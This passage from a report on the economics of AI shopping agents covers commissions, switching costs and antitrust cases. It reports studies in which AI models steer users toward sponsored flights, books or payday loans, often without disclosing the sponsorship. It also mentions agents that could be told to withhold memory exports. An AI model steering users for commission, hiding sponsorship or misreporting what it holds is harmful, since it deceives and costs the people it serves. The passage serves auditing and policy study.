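Large agent providers might also welcome an expensive certification standard. If certification cost $5 million a year, Meta would pay 50 cents per user for Muse's 10 million users, while a start-up with 100,000 users would pay $50 per user. Start-ups might be unable to afford that, so a rule that stopped marketplaces from excluding agents could still leave customers with only a few to choose from.

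## Whether an agent serves its user or its owner

An agent that has access to every shop may still steer its user towards whichever seller pays the agent's provider most. If agents do this, sellers may have to pay for recommendations as they now pay for sponsored listings, and easier comparison would not remove the rent.

### How much the user's interest counts

Suppose an agent gives each option a score and picks the highest:

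*w* × (value to user) + (1 − *w*) × (commission)

The value to the user is what the product is worth to them minus its price. The weight *w* is 1 if the agent ignores commission and 0 if it ignores the user.

Option A is worth $12 to the user and pays the provider $1. Option B is worth $9 and pays $5. A scores 1 + 11*w* and B scores 5 + 4*w*, so the agent picks A only if *w* exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. At a lower weight it picks B, which costs the user $3 and earns the provider an extra $4. The provider could refund the user $3.50 and leave both better off than under A, but it has little reason to unless it has to compete for users.

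The weight also affects what sellers pay. The table shows how much more B's seller must pay than A's to win the recommendation, and what A's seller must pay to keep it if B's seller offers $10.

| Weight on the user (*w*) | Extra commission B needs to win | What A must pay if B offers $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3 | $7 |
| 0.6 | $4.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $9 | $1 |
| 0.9 | $27 | Nothing |
| 1 | No amount is enough | Nothing |

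If A's seller pays the amount in the last column, the user gets the better product in every row. But at a weight of 0.5, the provider collects $7 for recommending it. A provider can therefore earn a rent from its ability to steer users even when it doesn't steer them, and A's seller may raise its price to recover the fee.

The weight should be higher when users pay for the agent themselves, can recognise a bad choice and can easily leave. It should be lower when sellers supply most of the provider's income, or when people buy something rarely and struggle to judge it, as with insurance. The provider's temptation is greatest when it sells one of the products itself. If the provider made $15 on each sale of B, the agent would pick A only at a weight above 0.82.

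Better models will not necessarily serve their users more faithfully. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of AI companies that sell both advertising and subscriptions, points out that a model that better understands what a user wants is also better at matching advertisements to that user. But sponsored answers can weaken trust in the assistant, which gives the company a reason to limit them.

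### What models do when their instructions favour a sponsor

A provider can influence how a model weighs the user's interests against the provider's own through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour those airlines. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost slightly more than half as much.

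Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose jobs suggested a high income and 49% of users whose jobs suggested a low income.

In another test, the user had already chosen a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, but on average 65% of a model's sponsored suggestions did not disclose the sponsorship.

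The researchers also fitted an equation much like the rule above, in which the model weighs the user's gain against the company's. Most models' recommendations depended on what the user could afford, but less consistently on the size of the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study with the older GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

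GPT-3.5 therefore mostly followed the suggestion to favour sponsors unless the user seemed too poor to pay, rather than weighing the user's dollars against the company's. A provider that wanted to apply the rule exactly could calculate the scores in ordinary software and have the model present the winning option.

Instructions can also fail to make a model put the customer first. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer, the rate at which the models recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90%. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended it less often whichever side the instructions favoured.

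Users can protect themselves to some extent. Maier and colleagues added a request of no more than 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten models with downloadable weights, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. But each model was shown both the sponsored flight and the cheaper one, which differed mainly in price. The request would not help if the provider left the cheaper flight off the list, and it would help less with products that differ in quality.

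Comparison also helps little when the best choice is to buy nothing. In the same study, a user described money troubles to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders. The ten models named a lender or payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

### An experiment with 2,012 readers

Whether steering earns money depends on how people respond to it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

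Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

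| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

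Placement alone had little effect. Neither the effect on the search page nor the difference between that page and the neutral chatbot was statistically significant. The large increase came only when the researchers told the models to persuade, and it was similar for all five.

The models rarely invented facts. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often warned against the other books or praised them only faintly. Conversations in which the model played down the alternatives were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. Since the models chose their own tactics, this does not prove which tactic worked, but it suggests that describing the recommended product accurately is not enough to protect the buyer.

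The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so labels may have a small effect that it missed. More than half of the people who saw the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

This kind of persuasion brought sellers of sponsored books about 34 more choices per 100 people than listing those books first. If each choice were a purchase that earned the seller $3, the sellers together would pay up to $103 per 100 people for the extra sales.

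However, the experiment did not show that persuasion left people with books they valued less. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by a non-significant 1 percentage point in the search group.

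One reason may be that the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others. In terms of the rule, B was worth about as much to the user as A. Real sponsors may be companies whose products need help to sell, or whose prices include the commission. Persuasion may also have made people value the book more, in which case their willingness to keep it is weak evidence that it suited them. The experiment covered a single choice of a cheap product, so it can't show whether people would learn to distrust an agent after several disappointing purchases.

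### What sways an agent that shops by itself

If an agent makes the purchase itself, nobody has to persuade the user. A marketplace or seller can try to influence the agent instead, even if the agent's provider takes no commission.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and recorded what Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose. All three chose cheaper and better-rated products more often, as a careful shopper would. But they also chose products in the top row more often, and each model chose different columns more often. Claude was five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner.

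The researchers also measured the effect of labels on a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These results weaken the prediction that agents will ignore paid positions. A seller who buys a place in the top row gets both the better position and the "sponsored" label. The study's estimates imply that moving the same product from the bottom row to a sponsored place directly above would raise its share to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini. Marketplaces could therefore keep selling such places, at least for some agents.

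A marketplace can also award its own badge. When Claude was the agent, a seller that gained the "Overall Pick" badge could have raised its price by 92% without selling less than before. If the marketplace gave the badge to sellers that paid higher commissions, it could steer an agent that was loyal to its user without the agent's provider knowing.

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the position bias remained when they received a plain text list instead of a page. Telling them to put price first reduced the badge's effect. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the exact figures may not apply to agents in late 2026. For the same reason, Allouah and colleagues want developers to publish a profile of each model's buying patterns.

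Sellers can adapt too. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. The share did not change significantly in three-quarters of cases, but the largest gain was almost 24 points.

### When platforms and sellers both learn these biases

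Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what might happen if a platform and its sellers learned by trial and error what makes an agent buy. In each round, the platform decided how much weight to give quality and sellers' payments when ranking products. Six sellers decided how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. The agent followed a fixed formula that included a preference for top positions, which was based partly on the results of Allouah and colleagues.

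After 20,000 rounds, consumers' gain (the quality of what they bought minus its price) was 37% lower than in a market with honest rankings and descriptions. If only the platform learned, their gain was 27% lower. If only the sellers learned while the platform ranked by quality, it was 10% higher, because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions.

Affonso calls the result "vertical tacit collusion", although the platform and sellers never communicate or agree. Each pursues its own profit, and its tactics make the other's more profitable. Competition authorities normally look for coordination, so they might find nothing to prosecute.

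The sellers' tailored descriptions harmed consumers only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment, in which case they cut consumers' gain by 69%. When payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking or less, the descriptions raised that gain by 7% to 9%. A rule that made platforms give some weight to quality might therefore prevent the worst outcome in the simulation, but platforms would still have a reason to favour sellers that paid more.

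The harm disappeared when Affonso removed the agent's biases. A provider might get a similar result by shuffling the list several times and choosing the product the agent picks most often. This would take more computing, and it would work only if the marketplace let the agent see the whole list.

### Google Shopping and the single answer

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under EU competition law for favouring its own price-comparison service in its search results, a practice known as self-preferencing. Google displayed its service in a prominent box at the top, while its algorithms pushed rival services down. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four, and the first page received about 95% of clicks. The Commission cited evidence that traffic to certain rivals had suddenly fallen by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany.

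The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in 2024. The judges relied on Google's dominance in general search, its different treatment of its own service and its rivals, and the rivals' inability to effectively replace the traffic they lost, rather than treating all self-preferencing as illegal. Google had to treat rivals and its own service equally, which it did by letting rivals bid for places in the box, so they had to pay for access.

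The same theory of harm (the explanation of how conduct damages competition) could apply to an agent. If most people relied on Gemini to choose a hotel and it favoured Google's own booking links, rival booking services would lose customers in much the same way. They might lose them faster, because an agent that gives one answer shows no lower-ranked results. With a single answer, a small change in the weight can also move every sale at once. In the earlier example, lowering *w* from 0.58 to 0.56 would switch every user with those preferences from A to B.

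Proving that the agent treated rivals unequally would be harder. A search page can show two services side by side, but a single answer has to leave one out, so equal treatment would have to mean judging both by the same standard. An authority could check how often the agent recommended the rival's service to users who would be better off with it. If Gemini recommended Google's service to 80% of all users, that alone would prove little, since it might be the better service for 80% of them.

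Proving dominance is another obstacle. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, but that does not make any one of them dominant. A competition authority could instead argue that a company was using its power in another market, such as search or phone software, to promote its agent.

The Google Shopping case does not directly cover an agent that favours whichever outside seller pays most. The French authority treats this as a separate risk, in which an intermediary discriminates between its business partners. Consumer law may be more useful because it also applies to companies that are not dominant. For example, Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that payments affect it.

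The French authority found that agents still usually give at least three options in reply to a shopping question, and that providers set this number in their instructions to the agents. Providers told the authority that advertising cannot affect their answers because a separate system selects the advertisements. They did not give it the same assurance about other commercial partnerships, which could include commissions.

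### Why labels fit agents badly

A "Sponsored" label works best when a buyer can see which result a company paid for and skip it. But an agent may reduce ten hotels to one sentence of advice. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that there is then no separate result to label.

Sponsors may also pay for influence that doesn't mention their products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that tells someone to invest in a good treadmill because the leading treadmill maker has paid for such advice. The advice names no brand, so there is no product to label as sponsored, and the user may never consider running outdoors.

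Providers have a reason to make labels on paid recommendations easy to miss. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advertisement for a product the user was looking for made the AI seem less neutral and reduced trust in it. A provider that labels clearly may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to do so.

A more informative notice could list the commissions and the option the agent would have ranked first without them. In the example, the user would learn that the provider earns $5 from B and $1 from A, and that A would otherwise have come first. Salvi and colleagues tested only a general warning and a label, so their results do not show how buyers would respond to this kind of notice. A notice would also come too late if the agent had already bought B.

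### How outsiders could audit an agent

The most direct way to audit an agent is to change only the commission. An auditor could give the agent the same user and the same two products many times, with a commission on B of $1 in some runs and $5 in others. If the agent chose B more often at $5, the commission must have influenced it. The auditor could also estimate the weight by raising B's commission until the agent switched from A to B. A switch at $5 implies a weight of 4/7, and a switch at $13 implies 0.8.

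Outsiders normally can't change the commissions that sellers pay on a working agent's recommendations. They could compare the recommendations before and after a seller changed its commission, if they knew about the change and prices and stock stayed the same.

Liu's TourMart is a prototype of a paired audit for travel agents. An AI model that knew the commission wrote a message to sell a holiday. Simulated travellers received this message and, for comparison, a plain list of facts about the same holiday. Across 143 pairs, the sales message increased acceptances by 7.7 percentage points when one AI model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when another did. The second result was not statistically significant, but a larger run found a significant increase of 3 points. Liu chose cases where the traveller was already close to accepting, so the effect on typical bookings would probably be smaller.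 The comparison also combines the effect of the commission with that of sales language. Adding a friendly message written without knowledge of the commission would separate the two.

In May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence put 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-up requests for specific offers to ChatGPT and Gemini, and recorded which websites they used. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 initial questions but cited it in only two answers, so a user who checked the citations would have missed one of its main sources.

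Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, for 68 of the initial questions, more than any other source. ChatGPT consulted it for 30. Favouritism could explain the difference, but so could the two companies' different search tools. The test did not measure whether payments changed the recommendations, and the authority warned that its results had no statistical significance. The test also used the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for software developers, which may behave differently from the apps people use.

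An auditor who reads whole conversations can still miss steering. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, describes two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. One is more comfortable, and the other is better on a third feature. An assistant steering users toward the comfortable pair asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life. Two users both answer "comfort" and get the same recommendation, although one of them cares most about the third feature, which the assistant never mentioned. Their transcripts are identical, so the auditor cannot tell which user got the wrong headphones.

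In Li's test with simulated shoppers, such questions raised the sponsored product's share of choices from 40% to 70%, but only when Li told the model to leave out the rival's strength. When Li told it only that the platform would benefit from a sale, the choices did not change.

The measurements can also mislead. Maier and colleagues used three AI models to judge the same 1,000 replies, and the share counted as sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. An early version of their test gave 4.7% because the judging model ran out of space before it could answer. A regulator that set a limit on steering would need to specify the test in detail and publish the code, as the French authority did for its experiment.

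Auditors would also need to repeat their tests after each model update and simulate different kinds of user, since the models studied by Wu and colleagues treated rich and poor customers differently. For a reliable result, they would need to see the provider's instructions, commission rates and records of what the agent considered, which a company is unlikely to hand over unless the law requires it. The commission rates matter even if every recommendation is sound. In the earlier example, A's seller paid $7 to keep a recommendation that A deserved anyway, and an audit that looked only at what users bought would miss that payment.

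## Whether users can change agents

Users will leave an agent that steers them too hard if they notice the steering and can switch without losing much. A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or quality by changing provider. The higher this cost, the worse the deals an agent can give users before they leave.

### How a switching cost becomes a rent

Suppose someone has bought things through the same agent for two years. The agent has a record of their sizes, the brands they sent back and when they can take deliveries. Teaching all this to a new agent would cost them $60 in time and early mistakes. If they plan three years ahead, they will switch only if the new agent would save them more than $60 over that period. So their current agent can cost them up to $20 a year in worse deals before they leave.

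The provider can profit from this tolerance. In the earlier example, an agent that picked option B instead of option A cost the user $3 and earned its provider an extra $4. It could do this six times a year, costing the user $18 and earning the provider $24. With 10 million such users, the provider would collect an extra $240 million a year without improving its service.

The most an agent can cost a user each year depends on the cost of moving and on how far ahead the user plans:

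| Cost of moving | Plans one year ahead | Plans three years ahead | Plans ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $20 | $6 |
| $30 | $30 | $10 | $3 |
| $15 | $15 | $5 | $1.50 |

People who don't plan far ahead can lose much more than the move would have cost. If the user in the example looks only three years ahead, they compare $54 in savings, at $18 a year, with the $60 cost of moving, and stay. If they make the same comparison every year, after ten years they have lost $180 in savings to avoid a single $60 cost.

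A rival could offer new users $60 to join, but only if it expected to earn the money back, perhaps by steering them later. Unlike a shop that charges everyone the same price, an agent provider can also see how long each user's history is and steer long-standing users more. The $20 limit applies only to losses that users notice.

### Defaults, memory and linked services

A default is the option people get if they don't choose one. Google's Gemini can come preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners in France use, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. Companies without such products have to negotiate for a place in another company's. Perplexity has an agreement with Samsung, and xAI has one to put its agent Grok in the search bar of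 the messaging app Telegram.

Changing a default may take only a minute. People stay with defaults mainly because many of them never consider the alternatives, and so never compare $60 with $20 a year.

By contrast, the cost of leaving an agent that remembers its user rises with use. A new agent lacks the old conversations and the "project" spaces where people store standing instructions for their work. If each further year of use added $20 to the cost of teaching a new agent, switching would cost the user in the example $120 after three more years, and the user would put up with losing $40 a year rather than switch.

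The third kind of lock-in comes from links to the provider's other services. An agent that can read its user's mail, calendar and receipts can reorder a part or schedule a delivery without asking for details. Google's Gemini can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Contacts and Google Pay, which are among the products in Colville's count. Rival agents can connect to many such services, but companies told the French authority that an outside agent often gets shallower access and is harder to set up. They also said permissions remain difficult to handle safely, and that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, still changes often.

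Missing connections to other services cost the user something every year, whereas re-teaching an agent costs $60 once. If Gemini's access to Gmail were worth $15 a year more to the user than a rival's connection, Google's agent could cost them up to $35 a year more than the rival before they left, made up of $20 for re-teaching and $15 for the better connection. Planning further ahead would spread the $60 over more years, reducing the $20 but not the $15.

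A company can also block a rival's access entirely. In January 2026 Meta shut other companies' AI chatbots out of WhatsApp's interface for businesses, leaving only its own assistant there. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access while it investigated, PPC Land reports.

Businesses that change agents also have to retrain staff, connect the new agent to their own systems and accept lower output for a while, and some have signed multi-year contracts. An agent that handles a company's purchasing may therefore be harder to replace than one that handles a person's own shopping.

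### United States v. Google: what a default is worth

The most detailed evidence on defaults comes from internet search. The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and a group of states brought a related case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search. He based this finding on contracts under which Apple, Samsung, mobile networks and browser makers set Google as their default search engine in return for a share of its advertising revenue.

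Google paid $26.3 billion under such contracts in 2021, according to the judge's opinion. It paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022. About half of all searches in the United States went through phones and browsers that the contracts covered. Another 20% went through user-downloaded copies of Google's browser, Chrome, which also used Google by default.

Google argued that people used its search engine because it was the best, and that they could easily choose another. Judge Mehta agreed that its quality was high, but found that most people search by habit and that many do not know they can change the default. He pointed to Microsoft's browser, Edge, where Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is the default. Bing handled about 80% of searches on Edge, although Google handled nearly 90% of searches nationwide. Some Edge users may prefer Microsoft's products, but the judge did not think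 this could explain the whole difference.

In 2020 Google estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and similar devices if it lost its default position on Apple's devices. So it expected most people to use the new default, even though they could have switched back.

Users do not always keep the default, though. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine in its Firefox browser in the United States in 2014, many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla restored Google as the default three years later. Users seem most likely to keep a default when the product is good enough that they do not look for another.

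The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for defaults. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused both requests. He thought ending the payments could badly hurt the companies that received them, some of which, like Mozilla, depended on the money. He barred Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Phone makers that take Google's money may now install rival products alongside Google's. Google also has to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, and supply them with search results for a time. In December 2025 the judge limited contracts for default placement to one year.

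Generative AI changed the case between the two rulings. At the first trial, in 2023, it hardly figured as a competitor to search. By 2025 tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information, and the judge thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than traditional search engines had been for years. He included the Gemini app in his order to stop Google from using the same exclusive contracts to dominate AI assistants. AI companies can also qualify for the search data.

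Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want a ban on payments for defaults. Without one, they argue, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

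Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Google and the government jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They still disagree in the trial court about what the order requires, and Google complains that the government's proposed measures go further than the judge intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

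Critics think the remedies are too weak. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, notes that a second federal judge has since declined to break up Google in a separate advertising technology case. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

The order bars Google from buying exclusivity for Gemini but lets it pay to make Gemini the default agent. Suppose the default agent on 100 million phones could earn $20 a year from each user by giving them worse deals. The default position would then be worth up to $2 billion a year. If several providers could afford to bid for it every year, the phone maker would get most of that money. The one-year limit would then reduce the agent provider's rent without reducing what users and sellers pay, unless the phone maker passed the money on through cheaper phones.

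### What the 84% figure measures

The Autorité de la concurrence gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a combined share of more than 84%. It took this figure from a French news report on data from Sensor Tower, a market research company that counts the people who use each assistant's mobile app or website (Sensor Tower, 2026).

Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the numbers behind the total:

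| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | More than 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 245 million | 10.3% |

Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time. That total appears to be the sum of all the assistants' users, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would count twice. The user counts include people who only chat as well as those who let an agent act for them, and they don't measure who buys what. They measure how many people each company can reach, but a company needs more than reach to charge sellers.

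Even so, the market is concentrated by ordinary standards. US competition authorities add up the squares of companies' percentage shares and treat a market as highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. The three leading assistants alone bring the total to about 3,030.

OpenAI looks stronger by other measures. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Many people who count as Gemini users may open it only occasionally. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek were the three leaders by time spent in assistants' mobile apps in early 2026, with nearly 90% of the total. That measure excludes websites, which Claude's users rely on more. Each agent's share of completed orders would be the most useful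 measure for sellers, but there are too few orders to predict much from it.

### Evidence that people move

ChatGPT's share of users has fallen since September 2025 and dropped below half for the first time in March 2026. Claude's share in the United States more than tripled over the period Sensor Tower studied. Grok's share of the app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, according to Fortune (2026), whose figures are not comparable with Sensor Tower's.

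These shifts do not show that many people changed agents. ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion users in May 2026, so its share could have fallen because other assistants attracted newcomers or people who also kept using ChatGPT. For example, if 60 of the 100 people in a market use one agent, and 35 of 50 newcomers choose other agents, the leader's share falls from 60% to 50% although nobody has left it. Newcomers have no memory stored with an agent to lose, so they can choose freely even if existing users feel stuck.

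There is some evidence of people leaving. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) describes a spike in removals of the ChatGPT app after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War. Those users had a reason to leave that they could read about in the news, but users get no such prompt when their agent quietly chooses a slightly worse hotel.

Gemini's growth shows that a market leader can lose market share quickly, but it may also show how well Google can promote an agent through its own products. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* argues for the second explanation, since several competitors can reach people through search, office software, phones and shops in ways that ChatGPT cannot. If that is why Gemini is gaining, users who leave ChatGPT could end up more closely tied to Google.

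OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that a company can succeed without controlling phones or office software. Neither had an operating system or a large messaging service when it started. OpenAI benefited from being first, while Anthropic reached businesses through partners such as cloud and workplace software companies. The French authority adds that agents lack the direct network effects of social media. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but they gain nothing directly when their friends use the same agent. A popular agent may still attract more shops and developers, which makes it more useful to all its users.

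People can also try a second agent without giving up the first. The French authority reports that users often have several, because basic versions are free and some agents are better at particular tasks. But Apptopia (2026), which tracks mobile apps, found that only about 20% of AI users had at least two AI apps. The share who use more than one agent is probably higher, since some people use a second one through a website or search engine.

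People who use several agents may still depend on one of them for shopping. If someone writes code with Claude and buys groceries through ChatGPT, a grocer can reach that person's shopping agent only through OpenAI. The grocer then faces the same competitive bottleneck as if the customer used only ChatGPT.

### Moving an agent's memory

Anthropic began promoting a tool in March 2026 that lets people bring their history to Claude from another assistant. It works in four steps:

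1. Claude supplies a written request for everything the old agent has recorded about the user.
2. The user pastes the request into the old agent, such as ChatGPT.
3. The old agent writes out what it has recorded.
4. The user pastes the answer into Claude.

Google introduced a very similar feature for Gemini in France a few weeks later. Both tools transfer a summary rather than the full record. The summary might contain a shoe size and a dislike of wool, but not the hundreds of choices the old agent used to work out how much the user will pay for faster delivery. The user must also give the new agent permission to access their mail, shops and payment methods.

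Suppose the $60 cost of moving consists of the following parts, and an import tool reduces some of them:

| What the user has to rebuild | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and preferences the user stated | $20 | $2 |
| Habits the agent worked out from past choices | $15 | $10 |
| Project instructions and repeat orders | $10 | $8 |
| Connections to accounts and payment methods | $15 | $15 |
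| Total | $60 | $35 |

A user who plans three years ahead will now leave once the old agent costs them more than about $11.70 a year, instead of $20. Users who never import anything may also benefit if the provider can't tell which users are ready to leave.

The tools depend on the old provider's cooperation. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that a provider could instruct its agent to refuse such requests. The provider could also have the agent answer but omit the most useful details, which the user would find hard to detect. The tools also make only a single copy, which is soon out of date if the user keeps both agents, because each learns things that the other does not. Today's tools therefore help people who want to leave an agent more than people who want two agents to compete for each purchase.

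The authority wants users to be able to switch agents without significant loss of information or functions. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires some large platforms to let users transfer their data, but companies told the authority that the law had not yet made services work together consistently.

In principle, the new agent could do most of the move itself. It could question the old agent, read through downloaded conversations, rebuild the project instructions and set up the repeat orders again. The user would only need to approve access to accounts and payments. If this took ten complex tasks, the computing would cost about $12 at the rough French estimate of $1.20 each. A provider that expected to earn more than that from a new user might do it for free. Agents would then make it easier to leave an agent, just as optimists expect them to make it easier to leave a bank or a tax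 adviser.

But the new agent needs access to the user's account with the old provider, which has as much reason to refuse as Amazon has to refuse Muse. The old provider can reasonably cite security, since an agent's memory may hold medical questions, travel plans and other people's messages. If the memory were stored on the user's own device, any agent they chose could read it without the old provider's permission, but the largest providers have more to gain from keeping the memory themselves.

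### Whether more data keeps improving an agent

If an agent kept improving with every purchase, a newcomer could never catch up, even if nothing stopped users from switching. The French authority expects data on users' requests and satisfaction to improve agents continuously, and warns that this can strengthen established providers. It bases this on reasoning and on what companies told it, and does not measure the size of the effect.

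Simple statistics suggest that what an agent learns about one person's stable tastes soon stops mattering. Suppose an agent wants to estimate how much a user will pay for next-day delivery. Each purchase gives an estimate that is typically wrong by $10. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* purchases is typically wrong by $10 / √*n*:

| Purchases observed | Typical error | Time needed at 20 purchases a year |
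|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | Less than a month |
| 4 | $5 | 10 weeks |
| 25 | $2 | 15 months |
| 100 | $1 | 5 years |
| 400 | $0.50 | 20 years |

The first 25 purchases reduce the error by $8, and the next 375 reduce it by only $1.50. A new agent would be almost as good as the old one after just over a year, or sooner if it imported a summary. Tastes also change, so a record from ten years ago may no longer help.

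For rare purchases, however, an agent has to learn from other buyers. Someone who buys a mattress once a decade will never give it 25 examples, and a provider with more users has more mattress buyers to learn from. Search engines face the same problem with rare searches. In the Google case, Judge Mehta cited a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93% had appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing. He found that user data still helped Google answer unusual searches long after it had more than enough for common ones.

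*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Patrick Bajari and colleagues, 2019) examined Amazon's forecasts of weekly sales. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, though by less and less. Adding more products to the data mostly made no difference. Forecasting sales is easier than working out what an individual wants, so the result is only a rough guide to what agents can learn.

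There is some reason to doubt that data alone decides which companies succeed. Claude gained 245 million users while competing with companies that had far more data about consumers, and the French authority observes that the underlying AI models are becoming more similar in performance. It considers a lack of data less of a barrier for specialised agents, and thinks that in business use, a customer's own records might replace the data a newcomer lacks. But the leading models have become similar mainly at tasks such as writing, coding and answering questions. Shopping may depend more on records of what people bought, returned and complained about, and new companies have few of these.

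Data portability can help a new agent learn about a user who switches to it, but it does not transfer what the old provider learned from its other users. If that pooled data turns out to matter for rare purchases such as mattresses and insurance, the largest provider could give its users slightly worse deals than it is able to and still offer better ones than a rival without such data.

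## What platforms charge, and how high agent fees could go

Users who stay with one agent are valuable to its provider partly because sellers will pay to reach them. No agent provider has yet collected large fees from many sellers, so the best guides to what one might charge are the fees of today's intermediaries and the court cases about them.

### What sellers pay today

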